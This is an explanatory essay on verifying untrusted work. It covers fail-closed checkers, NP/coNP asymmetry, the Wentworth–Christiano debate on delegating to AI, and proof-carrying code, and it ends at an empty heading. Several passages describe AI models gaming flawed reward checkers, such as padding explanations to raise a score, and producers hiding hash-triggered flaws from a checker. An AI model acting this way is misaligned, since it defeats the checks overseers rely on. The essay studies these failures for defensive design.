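# Rejecting what cannot be verified and requiring the producer to supply the proof

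## Producers, checkers and the three possible verdicts

Anyone who uses a program or calculation from a source they do not trust, such as a stranger or an AI model, has to decide how to check it. Redoing the work usually takes too much effort, so the recipient runs an easier check, which sometimes neither confirms the work nor finds a fault in it. Under an old rule in computer science, the recipient then rejects the work and leaves it to the maker to come back with something easier to verify, along with a proof. How well this rule works, and how much good work it rejects, depends on details that require some terminology to describe.

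A company might run a server that lets customers upload small programs to read and sort incoming network messages. The company gives each program a block of 4,096 bytes of memory. A program that writes outside its block could corrupt another customer's data or take over the machine, so before running a program, the company wants to know that it will stay inside its block.

The customer is the producer, the untrusted party that makes an output and wants it accepted. The company's checker is the trusted procedure that decides whether the server may run the program. The specification is the precise statement of the property that the checker confirms, here that the program never writes outside its 4,096 bytes on any input. It covers only where the program writes, so a program that sorts every message into the wrong pile can still meet it.

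Sometimes the producer sends a certificate, which is extra data that lets the checker confirm the property with little computation. Witnesses and proofs are particular kinds of certificate. Suppose the program has a loop that fills a table with four-byte entries. The customer can attach a note to the loop stating that whenever the program writes an entry, the entry's position lies between 0 and 1,023. Working out that range from the code might be hard, but the checker can easily confirm it by establishing that the position starts in the range, that one more pass through the loop keeps it there, and that 1,024 entries of four bytes fit in the block.

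A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that lacks the property. Accepting such an output is a false acceptance. A checker is complete if it accepts every output that has the property, with its certificate where the rules require one. Failing to accept such an output is a false rejection. A checker can easily be sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. Being both for all programs is impossible in general, for the same reason that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. If memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but finding the answer can still take too long to be practical.

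### What to do when the time runs out

A checker that must finish within a minute has three possible verdicts on a program: confirmed, refuted or undecided. The verdict is undecided when the checker runs out of time or stops early without an answer.

Many program checkers translate their question into a logical formula and pass it to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. If the formula describes a run in which the program writes outside its block, "sat" comes with values that amount to a bad input, and "unsat" means that no such run exists. The third answer is "unknown". *SMT Solver Outputs*, a manual page for the solver cvc5, gives two possible reasons for this answer. The solver's method may be incomplete for that class of problem, or the solver may have hit a resource limit. *UnknownExplanation*, in cvc5's programmer's reference,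 lists separate codes for running out of time, running out of memory and meeting an unsupported feature.

The Competition on Software Verification, an annual contest for program checkers, gives some idea of how often tools fail to reach an answer. Each tool receives a program and a property and has 15 minutes of processor time to answer True or False. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that CPAchecker, the top-ranked tool in the largest category, solved 8,053 of 14,375 tasks. It also gave two wrong answers and 365 right ones whose witness no validating tool could confirm. The remaining tasks, nearly 6,000 or about 41 percent, had no usable answer. The benchmarks are not a sample of everyday code, and the share would differ elsewhere, but a policy for undecided cases clearly matters.

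The company could run the same checking software under either of two rules. A fail-open rule accepts an output unless the checker finds a flaw in it. A fail-closed rule accepts an output only if the checker confirms it, so a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" result counts as a rejection. If the company fails closed, no flawed program runs as long as the checker's confirmations are right, but every good program that the checker can't decide on is falsely rejected. If it fails open, all the undecided programs run, and the flawed ones are false acceptances.

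The contest's scoring strongly favors answering "unknown" over guessing. Under the rules in *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024), a tool gets 0 points for "unknown", 2 for a correct True and 1 for a correct False, and loses 32 for a wrong True and 16 for a wrong False. If a tool guessed True whenever it got stuck, more than 16 in 17 of those guesses would have to be right to raise its score. That applies only in categories that require no witness for a True answer, because elsewhere a right answer without a confirmed witness earns nothing. In 2026, ESBMC-kind gave 9,729 right answers in the same large category, over a thousand more than CPAchecker, but came second because validators confirmed too few of its witnesses.

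Refusal by default has a long history in computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out design principles for systems that guard stored data, including "fail-safe defaults", under which nobody has access to anything unless a rule grants it. They argued that designers of a large system will think too little about some of the objects they are protecting, and that the resulting mistakes are easier to notice if access is refused by default. If the mechanism works by granting permission, a mistake tends to shut out somebody who should have access, and that person soon complains. If it works by listing what to forbid, a mistake tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed. A fail-closed checker applies the same reasoning to deciding which code may run.

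However, rejecting something is safe only if the recipient has a safe fallback, meaning whatever it uses or does after the rejection. The company with the server has an easy fallback, since it can keep running the old program. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, argues that denying access by default may no longer be sufficient for connected devices, cars and planes. An aircraft, for example, must keep flying safely after its computer refuses a command.

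### Showing a flaw and showing there is none

Checkers get stuck partly because of an asymmetry that a small formula brings out:

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b)

Each letter stands for true or false, and the formula is true when all three brackets are true. Setting both letters to true works, and anyone can confirm this by reading through the brackets once, without knowing how its proposer found the setting. A setting that works is called a satisfying assignment, and it is a short certificate for the claim that one exists. Even for a formula with a thousand letters, the certificate is just a list of a thousand trues and falses.

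Adding a fourth bracket, (not a or not b), leaves no assignment that works, because the old solution breaks the new bracket and each of the other three settings breaks one of the old ones. Trying all four settings is enough to show this, but with n letters there are 2ⁿ settings, which is more than 10³⁰ for n = 100. There is often a shorter proof. Here the first two brackets force a to be true whatever b is, and the last two force it to be false, which completes the proof. When cvc5 answers "unsat", it can also output a derivation of this general kind, so that another program can check the result independently. But nobody knows a form of certificate that stays short for every formula with no satisfying assignment.

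Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has names for the two sides of this. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate that is quick to check. In symbols, the answer for x is yes exactly when

there exists c, with |c| ≤ p(|x|), such that V(x, c) accepts,

where V is a fast checking procedure, |x| is the length of x and p is some fixed polynomial, so that the certificate c cannot be enormously longer than the question. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate, and its definition puts "for every c" in place of "there exists c". "Does some assignment work?" is in NP. "Do all assignments fail?" is in coNP. Most complexity theorists expect that questions of the second sort have no short certificates for "yes" in general, though that is unproved, and theorems on proof length cover only particular styles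 of proof.

Claims about programs divide the same way. "This program has a flaw" means that some input makes it write outside its block. That input is the certificate, and the checker confirms it by running the program on it and seeing the bad write. "This program has no flaw" means that every input is harmless. If messages run to 1,500 bytes, there are 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ messages of that length alone, and one safe run doesn't show that the rest are safe. With fixed limits on message length and the number of steps in a run, the claim of a flaw is in NP and the claim of no flaw is in coNP. Without those limits, a bad input still proves a flaw, but no general method can certify every safe program.

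The contest rules reflect the same asymmetry. A validator gets 1.5 minutes to check a witness that a program violates its property, and 5 minutes to check a witness that the program is correct. The contest supports no format for correctness witnesses for several kinds of program, including those with arrays or floating-point numbers. The 5-minute limit was 15 minutes until 2026. Beyer and Strejček say the cut is meant to encourage witnesses that are substantially easier to check than the original task is to solve, which is the purpose of a certificate.

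### What search does to a checker that fails open

So far, the undecided programs have been ones that customers happened to write. Suppose instead that a customer generates thousands of variants of a program, submits them all, and keeps the fastest one that the company accepts. Testing whether each write stays inside the block takes time, so variants that omit the tests run faster. The checker refutes the variants whose flaws it finds within a minute, but a fail-open rule accepts those whose flaws it misses, along with the safe ones. Some of these flawed variants are faster than the safe ones, so the search tends to select one even if the customer intends no harm. This is an effect of optimization pressure, the tendency of repeated search or training to find whatever scores best under the rule in force.

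An extreme case is easy to build on purpose. The program uses a cryptographic hash function to turn each message into a 256-bit number, and it writes outside its block only when that number equals one particular value. The customer got that value by hashing a message of its own, so it knows that the flaw is real and how to trigger it. The checker would have to work backwards from the value to a message, which cryptographers design such functions to prevent. The customer's message is a short certificate of the flaw, but only the customer has it, and the customer has no reason to hand it over.

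Optimizing a producer against a fixed fail-open checker risks pushing it toward outputs whose flaws the checker cannot find in time. The checker's good record on ordinary submissions is weak reassurance, because optimization changes what gets submitted. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring robot behaviour, describes this problem in scoring models. Optimization drives a robot's control policy toward inputs that the model scores wrongly, because the score is highest there, and a one-time correction stops working after the next round of training.

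Developers of AI models use automated checks as the reward in training, so the worry applies to them too. A reward can fail open by design. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when training teaches a model to bluff, the model receives a reward for calling a piece of code correct without a certificate, whether or not the code is correct.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the drift between a checker's score and the true score. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, by citing the features of the situation that decided it. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so they could compute exactly how faithful each explanation was while using a flawed checker to reward the model. One such checker gave credit when the cited features were enough to determine the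 decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, this checker's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to add irrelevant features, in one case citing eight when only three determined the decision. The same training with an exact checker raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

Their flawed checker could not detect padding, while the company's runs out of time, but in both cases only the score guides the search. Flawed checkers that still ranked better explanations above worse ones did no harm. The checker that missed padding caused damage in all ten replication runs, though the amount varied too much to predict.

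Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the drift should occur. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which is how a fail-open checker behaves if its refutations are all right. Training raises the total probability of acceptance, with no regard to how that total divides between correct responses (G) and accepted errors (H). Call the errors' share of accepted responses q. In their idealized model of training as a smooth climb, q grows exactly when

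(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here N is the group of rejected responses, and each s is the direction to move the model's parameters to make its group of responses more likely. The term with q in front is never negative and grows with q, so errors that already pass lead to more errors passing. The other term is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. It can also be negative enough to shrink the share of errors. Drift is therefore common but not inevitable, and it can start or stop partway through training.

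A monitor that reads only the training records cannot detect whether the checker has accepted wrong responses. Moya and colleagues compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the training records have the same statistics. More verdicts from the same checker do not help. The correction they propose needs audits, in which another source reveals whether particular accepted responses were correct.

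## The argument for sending back whatever cannot be checked

If the company runs only the programs its checker confirms, the customer no longer gains anything from a flaw the checker can't find. A search through thousands of variants will favor programs that are both fast and easy to confirm. In an online exchange with John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for sending back work that is hard to check. They disagreed about whether people can safely delegate work to AI systems, including systems more capable than the people delegating.

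### Wentworth's halting example and Christiano's answer

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that checking work can be harder than producing it. People who are hopeful about delegation often say the opposite, as it is easier to check a password than to guess it. Wentworth objects that this intuition comes from problems in NP, where verification is easy by definition because every "yes" has a short certificate. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is trivial, since an empty program will do, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it halts.

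In the example, the writer has to find one halting program and may pick the simplest, while the judge has to be ready for anything anyone might submit.

Christiano replied that the judge can decline the hard cases. Suppose Christiano asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. The maker can easily meet the request with a 12-inch pile. If the maker brings one of 6.000001 inches, judging it would take precise instruments and some agreement on what "tall" means, but Christiano can ask for a taller pile. He treats programs the same way. Somebody who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. The recipient can ask for a different program without settling whether this one halts.

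Wentworth answered that borderline cases are only part of the problem. An adversary can search for something that the judge will wrongly pass, and asking such a producer for another try looks less promising. The search may find cases that fool both the judge and the judge's tools. A producer can do this without ill will. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay on how AI models game their training, describes a model in ordinary training as in some sense adversarial to the checks that supply its reward, because it is maximizing their output.

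Repeated attempts can get a flawed program past a reviewer who rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a reviewer passes one flawed program in a thousand, and these errors are independent. A producer that submits a thousand flawed programs gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Sending back every program that leaves the reviewer unsure doesn't lower that figure, because the reviewer felt sure about the ones that got through. A sound checker never passes a flawed program, so the probability stays at zero however many the producer submits.

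Christiano granted part of this in his next comment. If he wanted a program that halts, he would write one that obviously does, and send back any program where he couldn't tell. A producer could still hide a subtle trick in a program, making it seem obvious that the program runs forever when it actually stops. But he pointed out that Rice's theorem, which people often cite to show that checking programs is hopeless, has no bearing on how easy such tricks are to make. For any nontrivial question about what programs do, the theorem rules out a procedure that answers correctly for every program. The programming newsletter Computer Things notes that a checker for a specific domain and specific classes of input may still be possible.

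Christiano relies on critics to expose hidden tricks. If a program looks fine but contains a flaw, he expects that someone could point out the flaw, and he would then no longer think the program was obviously fine. Finding a security hole in code can be extremely hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy. He expects AI systems to help people oversee other AI systems by pointing out flaws that people can then confirm.

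Another commenter asked how the cycle of finding and fixing problems could ever end. People can fix each problem that critics report and ask again, but when the reports stop, they still have no proof that no problems remain. Critics can therefore make a judge much harder to fool, but they can't guarantee that it is sound.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about how often people are fooled. Wentworth argued that nobody would notice a good enough trick, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such tricks are rare. He suggested looking for examples in obfuscated code contests. Christiano replied that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to spot, and can settle disputes about security holes by having someone carry out the attack. He had looked at results from a contest for C programs that hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking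 code, and found the attacks relatively easy for laypeople to recognize once someone pointed them out. This supports his view of critics, but human programmers wrote those entries, and Christiano himself said the relevant question is whether a slightly superhuman AI could find attacks that are harder to recognize.

Part of the dispute is about how reliable a judge has to be. Wentworth observed that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if making an error carried the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful probability of catching fraud is enough to make delegation work. That seems right for a contractor who fears losing future business. It is much less reassuring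 if a single accepted flaw could be catastrophic, or if a producer who is caught loses nothing and can try again.

### Asking for a proof along with the program

A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argued that the halting example is flawed because the producer supplies a program without a proof that it halts. In complexity theory, verifying an answer means checking a proof of it. If the judge complains and the producer responds with a proof that is too hard to check, the judge can send back both the program and the proof. The commenter admitted that this makes the judge's job easy "somewhat tautologically". The job is easy because the judge rejects anything that is hard to check, which leaves open whether the judge would accept anything useful.

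Some useful programs have short proofs that they halt. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, a and b, is a loop. While b is above zero, the program replaces a with b, and replaces b with the remainder from dividing the old a by the old b. The producer can attach a note stating that b gets smaller on every pass and never drops below zero. Dividing by b always leaves a remainder between 0 and b − 1, so the checker can confirm the note by examining a single pass. If b starts at 1,000, the loop ends after at most 1,000 passes. The checker only has to confirm the note for this program, so it doesn't need a general method for deciding whether programs halt.

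*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes the advantage of such notes precise. It proves that discovering true statements about a program's behavior is strictly harder than checking supplied ones when the range of possible statements is infinite. But it also proves a version of Rice's theorem for checking, so no checker can settle every supplied statement. A good note therefore needs enough detail for the checker to follow.

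The producer often has that detail already. One commenter suggested semiprimes, which are products of two primes, as a better example of something easy to generate but hard to verify. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but a judge who sees only the result has to factor it, which is slow for large numbers. If the producer sends 83 and 97 along with 8,051, for example, the judge only has to multiply them and test that each is prime. Both steps are quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits. The producer knew the factors before it knew the product, so supplying them as a certificate takes almost no extra work. An exception is a producer that needs to keep the factors secret, for example because they form a cryptographic key.

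Another comment describes making solutions hard to verify by writing a comprehensible program, inserting a lot of junk and shuffling the parts around. A producer facing a fail-open checker might do this to hide a profitable flaw. A fail-closed checker would accept the comprehensible program but probably reject the shuffled one, so the extra effort would only hurt the producer.

### Designing outputs so that someone can verify them

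Websites already restrict what people submit to make checking easier. Most don't let users post plain HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. Instead, as a commenter in the same thread pointed out, they accept a simpler notation such as Markdown or provide a visual editor. Users lose some control over how their posts look, but the website avoids a difficult security problem.

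Another commenter proposed a similar test for whether programs halt. It accepts any program that has no loops and no functions that call themselves. Every program that passes will halt, but the test rejects Euclid's method and most useful software. It could accept some of these programs if it allowed loops that come with a note like the one about b.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues that the halting problem doesn't prevent engineers from verifying their software, because they don't need to verify every possible program and can design their own systems to be verifiable. He and the physicist Max Tegmark apply this idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023), a plan for controlling advanced AI. They would require even an AI system whose workings nobody understands to supply safety proofs for the actions it recommends. A trusted machine could check those proofs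 without relying on the AI's good intentions.

The plan depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, so the search can be enormous, but checking a proof is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes time proportional to the length of its input. They also say that it is often better to create a program and its proof together than to write the program first and look for a proof afterwards.

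Designing for verification would change the kind of AI people run. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with safety proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. Instead, AI would help discover algorithms and then implement them as code that comes with proofs.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem. This is a good reason to trust a checked proof from an untrusted source, but the theorem may still leave out something important. One critic of Omohundro's proposals noted that a proof could show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is far less clear how to write down, let alone prove, that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server.

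Christiano has described what people give up when they refuse work they can't follow. He imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse it, but a policy of always refusing rules out many things the AI could do. Asking for an easier argument helps only if one exists and the AI can find it.

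### Four programs and four premises

To see what the company and its customer stand to gain or lose, suppose the customer has four versions of its program. Version A tests the position before every write. Version B omits those tests but is safe for a subtle reason involving the message format. Version C omits a necessary test. Version D contains an error that shows up on the first test message. The values below are what each version would be worth to the customer if the company ran it, excluding the damage a bad write could do to anyone else.

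| Version | Is it safe? | Checker's verdict without a certificate | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Confirmed | 10 |
| B | Yes | Undecided | 14 |
| C | No | Undecided | 20 |
| D | No | Refuted | 18 |

A fail-open rule excludes only D, so the customer submits C and gets 20. A fail-closed rule without certificates allows only A, so the customer gets 10. The best safe version, B, would give the customer 14, so the capability loss is 14 − 10 = 4.

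Now suppose the customer can write a proof for B at a cost of 1. B is then worth a net 13, more than A, so the customer supplies the proof and the capability cost falls to 1. The customer will do this whenever the proof costs less than 4. Nobody can write a valid proof for C, because C isn't safe.

More generally, let v(x) be the value of output x to the producer, and let k(x) be the cost of getting the checker to confirm it. This cost is zero for A and infinite for C. The producer chooses the output with the largest v(x) − k(x), and

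capability cost = (largest v(x) among good outputs) − (largest v(x) − k(x) among all outputs).

The formula applies if the producer wants acceptance and has at least one output worth submitting. To conclude that the rule leads the producer to something both good and useful, we need four premises:

1. The checker's acceptances are sound.
2. The specification covers what matters to the recipient.
3. The producer may choose among many outputs.
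4. The producer can certify at least one useful output within the checker's limits.

Without soundness, the search can go back to flawed outputs. Suppose a bug in the checker lets the customer forge a certificate for C at a cost of 3. C is then worth 17, compared with 13 for B with its honest proof. C would be worth more than B at any forgery cost below 7. The model that Arunkumar and colleagues trained did not need to forge anything, because its checker could not detect padding.

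The specification matters even if the checker is perfect. A fifth version, E, might stay inside its block but use so much processor time that it slows down every other customer's programs. If E is easy to confirm and worth 16 to its owner, it beats B, and the checker correctly confirms that E has the specified property. The company can add a time limit to the specification once it notices the problem. For some goals, nobody knows how to write the specification. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post by Wentworth, one reply describes an AI that offers a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is best for the buyer's long-term values. The buyer couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct.

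Sending something back is worthwhile because the producer can choose what to supply instead. The company doesn't care which version it runs, so it can reject B and wait for A. A hospital that needs to know whether the software already in its patients' pacemakers is safe can't solve its problem this way. It can ask for different software, but it still needs an answer today about the old software. Wentworth's example is hard for the same reason if the judge must decide whether one particular program halts. Christiano's reply replaces that task with the easier one of obtaining some program that halts.

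The remaining premise can fail even when good outputs exist. If the customer had only B, C and D, and a proof for B cost 15, the customer would have nothing worth submitting and the company would keep running the old program, which is safe but perhaps expensive. A recipient who can't tolerate keeping the old program has a reason to start accepting undecided programs, which would let C back in.

### A judge who is unsure and a judge who is wrong

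A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* distinguishes two kinds of hard-to-verify output. In the first, the reviewer is unsure whether the output is correct, and can reject it or ask for an explanation. In the second, the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked a flaw. The commenter considers the second kind the risky one, but thinks it is rare with a good reviewer, who will ask for an explanation or a simpler version when code is too hard to follow.

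Sending work back helps only when the reviewer is unsure. It may even shift the risk toward flaws the reviewer overlooks, because a producer whose confusing work keeps being returned has a reason to make it look clear. An honest producer may find it easiest to do this by actually making the work clear, but a producer searching for whatever passes may do just as well with a misleading explanation.

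A formal proof helps because the checker applies fixed rules to each step, so the producer cannot get a proof accepted by making it seem clear. If the checker runs out of time, it rejects the proof. It can be wrong only if there is an error in the checker itself or elsewhere in the trusted base. Human judges can mistake feeling confident for having finished checking, so they can follow the rule of rejecting what they cannot verify only as well as they can recognize their own uncertainty.

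Wentworth believes that people are bad at verifying solutions even in familiar settings. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he attributes most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to whether verification is generally easy. He expects that if he researched an ordinary thing in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find defects that make his life worse and that would have been worth paying to fix. Because buyers don't notice these defects, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to run into the same problem. On his account, Christiano regards such cases as exceptions.

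One reader had the opposite experience, finding that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features. The reader also pointed out that a buyer with limited time can make a good purchase even if an expert with far more time could improve the product. Neither side offers a systematic survey, and Wentworth acknowledges that his view would take a lot of resources to test. He sees almost no chance that Christiano is basically right about verification, but still thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully outsource most alignment work to AI.

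Another commenter suggested that the answer depends on the domain, since an air conditioner is plausibly much harder to validate than a mathematical proof. The commenter wondered whether people could require an AI to write a validation proof for the alignment work they delegate to it, and expected this to make delegation safer and more useful for theoretical than for empirical work.

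## Proof-carrying code, where a program arrives with its proof

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a system that requires a proof with every program. Necula and Lee designed it for the kernel, the core of an operating system, which has unrestricted access to the machine. Users sometimes want the kernel to run small programs of their own, but a faulty one could corrupt anything. The usual protections were to interpret such programs one instruction at a time or to add safety tests to them, both of which slow down every run. With proof-carrying code, the kernel checks a proof once, before the program first runs.

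### From a program to a formula

To use the scheme, the company with the server would first publish a safety policy. The policy includes a precondition, which describes what the company guarantees when it starts a program, such as the address of the program's 4,096-byte block. It also lists the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use. Finally, it includes a verification-condition generator, a procedure that turns a program into a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.

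The generator starts at the last instruction and works backward. At an instruction that reads or writes memory, it adds the condition that the policy permits that access. At an instruction that changes a register (one of the processor's few built-in storage slots), it substitutes the new value for the register in the conditions collected so far. At a conditional jump, it requires each branch to be safe under the condition that makes the program take it.

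Suppose a program adds 8 to the number in register r0, puts the result in r1, and then writes to the address in r1. The write produces the condition writable(r1), and the addition turns this into writable(r0 + 8). The whole verification condition is

for every r0 and every state of memory: precondition ⇒ writable(r0 + 8),

where ⇒ means "implies".

A policy can express more than a range of permitted addresses. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. The precondition states these rules, so the verification condition is provable for a program that tests the tag before writing, but not for one that skips the test.

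To show that a proof of the verification condition is enough, Necula and Lee imagine a processor that behaves like the real one but stops before any forbidden read or write. They prove that if the condition has a proof, the imaginary processor never stops for this reason. A real processor, which has no such tests, will therefore behave the same way.

The customer sends the program and the proof together. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that both sides compute the verification condition, which is the formula to be proved. The customer needs it to know what to prove, and the company needs it to make sure the proof is about the program it received. The company's proof checker then confirms that each step follows the published rules and that the proof ends in the right formula. If the proof passes, the company can run the program any number of times without further tests. Otherwise,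 the company rejects the program, even if it is safe and the customer only made a slip in the proof.

The proof checker can be simple. Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a notation in which a formula corresponds to a type and a proof of it to an expression of that type. Checking a proof then means checking that an expression has the right type, much as a compiler confirms that a program never adds a number to a name. Their checker took about five pages of C, and they suggested that anyone who distrusted it could write another.

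### A loop and its invariant

A generator that followed a loop backward would never finish, because the end of the loop leads back to its start. So the producer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. The customer's note that a table position always lies between 0 and 1,023 was an invariant.

Necula and Lee (1998), in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, work through a program that adds up an array of n numbers. The array begins at address a, and each number takes four bytes. In simplified form, the program is:

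```
      set s to 0 and t to 0
top:  if t ≥ n, return s
      add the number at address a + 4t to s
      add 1 to t
      go to top
```

There is no test that t is a valid position, because the compiler removed it as unnecessary. The invariant that comes with the loop is t ≥ 0. Leaving out some routine facts about types, the verification condition is:

for every a and n, if a is the address of an array of n numbers and n ≥ 1, then

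- 0 ≥ 0, and
- for every t, if t ≥ 0 and t < n, then a + 4t is readable and t + 1 ≥ 0.

The first line of the conclusion shows that the invariant holds when the loop starts. The second covers any pass through the loop. A published rule permits reading position t of an array of length n if 0 ≤ t and t < n. The invariant gives the first condition, and the test at the top of the loop gives the second. Since t ≥ 0 implies t + 1 ≥ 0, the invariant still holds when the program returns to the top of the loop. The length of the proof does not depend on the length of the array.

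The customer could easily have chosen an invariant that doesn't work:

| Proposed invariant | True at the start? | Preserved by another pass? | Enough to make the read safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| t ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| t is a whole number | Yes | Yes | No, t might be −1 |
| 0 ≤ t < n | Yes | No, t reaches n after the last number | Yes |
| t ≠ −1 | Yes | No, −2 would lead to −1 | No, t might be −2 |

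The last proposal is true in every real run, since t starts at 0 and only goes up. It still fails because the checker examines one pass at a time and can use only what the invariant states about t. A useful invariant has to be strong enough to prove that the next memory access is safe and that the invariant will still hold on the next pass. Nobody has a general method for finding one, but checking a proposal takes a few steps of arithmetic, and the customer can supply the proof of those too.

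In 1996, Necula and Lee wrote their invariants by hand and described this as the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. Touchstone, their 1998 compiler for a safe subset of C, finds many invariants itself by looking for variables that only increase or only decrease inside a loop. If a variable starts at 0 and only increases, the compiler can add the invariant that it never falls below 0. The compiler has already worked out why each test it removes is unnecessary, so a separate proving program only has to repeat similar reasoning and write it down.

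They tried Touchstone on eight programs, including image filters and a sorting routine. After they added a one-line precondition to three of them, the compiler could remove every array test from six of the eight. The exceptions were a text-search algorithm and a decompression algorithm, where array positions depend on the contents of other data structures. Proving those positions valid would require complicated facts about the whole program. Touchstone left the tests in, and its versions of these two programs ran more slowly than those from ordinary C compilers. Across all eight programs, Touchstone's code was about 10 percent faster than code from the GNU compiler and about 12 percent slower than code from the computer manufacturer's compiler. Neither of those compilers checked array positions.

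A producer that can't find a proof can therefore often add a test and prove the slower program safe. This is the customer's choice between version B, which is fast but hard to certify, and version A, which tests every position. The loss in capability is roughly the time the tests take, as long as the program can check what the specification requires with little computation as it runs.

### The packet-filter experiment

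Necula and Lee's main experiment in 1996 used packet filters, small programs that inspect each message arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. The policy let a filter read the message and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. It also banned backward jumps, which ruled out loops, so every filter was certain to finish and none needed an invariant.

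They wrote four filters by hand in the machine-level language of the DEC Alpha processor, and had a theorem prover produce the proofs. On a 175-megahertz machine, the sizes and checking times were:

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
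| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof without help, thousands of times longer than it took to check one. Necula and Lee called their prover a toy. It sometimes got stuck on simple arithmetic until a programmer gave it a new fact, which it then stored.

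They measured running speed on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network. The proof-carrying filters ran about ten times faster than filters for the Berkeley Packet Filter, which is an interpreter. The proof-carrying filters were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a language with built-in safety tests, and about 25 percent faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts instructions to keep memory accesses inside a permitted region. Researchers have since adapted the Berkeley Packet Filter's descendant in the Linux kernel to accept proofs.

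The 25 percent figure is the best measure of the gain from the proofs, because the fault-isolated filters were the same hand-written code with tests added. The other two comparisons also reflect the skill that went into the hand-written versions. If anything, the 25 percent figure understates the gain, because Necula and Lee let the fault-isolated filters read a whole 2,048-byte region regardless of packet length, which made their tests faster.

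A proof is checked only once, so a filter that processes enough packets makes up the time spent checking. The TCP filter did so after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the observed network rate of roughly 1,000 packets a second, even 28,000 packets take less than half a minute. For a program that runs only a few times, adding tests would take less time than checking a proof.

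The experiment shows that proofs can be practical for loop-free programs of up to 47 instructions. Necula and Lee also tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum to detect transmission errors. It ran twice as fast as the standard version in the operating system's kernel, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. However, they had to write the loop's invariant themselves.

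### Altered programs and forged proofs

Suppose an attacker intercepts the customer's program on its way to the company and changes an instruction so that it writes outside its block. The company computes the verification condition from the program that arrives, so the formula now includes a condition that the original proof doesn't establish. The attacker could attach a valid proof of a different formula, but the checker would reject it because its conclusion doesn't match the formula the company computed. Altering a step of the proof usually makes it invalid.

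Some alterations pass the check. Swapping two registers throughout the program may leave the verification condition unchanged, so the old proof is still valid. An attacker could also write a new program with a new proof. In both cases the program still obeys the safety policy, so Necula and Lee describe tampering as either detectable or harmless.

A program that passes the check is harmless only to the company, and only in the ways the policy covers. An attacker could replace the customer's filter with one that discards every packet, along with a valid proof that it never writes outside its block. The customer would need a digital signature to prevent that. A signature shows who approved a program but not whether the program is safe, since somebody trustworthy can sign a program that contains a mistake.

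### Smaller proofs and smaller checkers

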